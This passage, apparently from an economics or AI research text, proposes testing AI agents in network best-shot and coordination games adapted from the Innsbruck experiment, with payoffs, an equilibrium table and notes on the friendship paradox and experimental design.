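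An experimenter could adapt the Innsbruck experiment of Charness and colleagues by telling each agent the best-shot payoffs (50 points for cooperating, and otherwise 100 if a neighbour cooperates and 0 if none does), its own number of links and the probability that the computer had drawn the densest of the three networks. The main test would be the agents with 2 links, which should free-ride when that probability is 0.2 and cooperate when it is 0.8. An agent that simply tends to cooperate, or tends not to, would do the same in both cases.

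Artificial agents would also allow experiments on networks large enough for neighbours' degrees to be nearly independent, which would be impractical with people. Agents would know the share of the population with each degree but not who their neighbours were. The table gives the equilibrium for two such populations with the same payoffs.

| Population | Links | Expected points from not cooperating | Prediction |
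|---|---|---|---|
| 60% have 1 link, 40% have 2 | 1 | 43 | cooperate |
| 60% have 1 link, 40% have 2 | 2 | 67 | do not cooperate |
| Half have 2 links, half have 10 | 2 | 31 | cooperate |
| Half have 2 links, half have 10 | 10 | 84 | do not cooperate |

Agents with 2 links should again switch, this time because their neighbours have more links in the second population. To choose correctly, they must allow for the friendship paradox. Only one neighbour in six has 2 links there. An agent that assumed half its neighbours had 2 links, and that all of those would cooperate, would expect 75 points from free-riding and choose wrongly.

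The same agents should also play the Innsbruck coordination game. An agent with 1 link can never gain by cooperating in that game, but in the first population above it should cooperate in the best-shot game. An agent that always cooperated, or never cooperated, would therefore fail in one of the two games.

The design would need several models, given how differently models behaved in Vaid's experiments. It would also need new wording and rescaled payoffs, because the Innsbruck results have been public since 2014 and a model may have encountered them in training. Some agents should decide only once, and others should play 40 rounds with feedback, as the participants in Innsbruck did. The single decisions would show whether a model can work out the equilibrium from the rules, and the repeated rounds would show whether it learns to play the equilibrium through experience.
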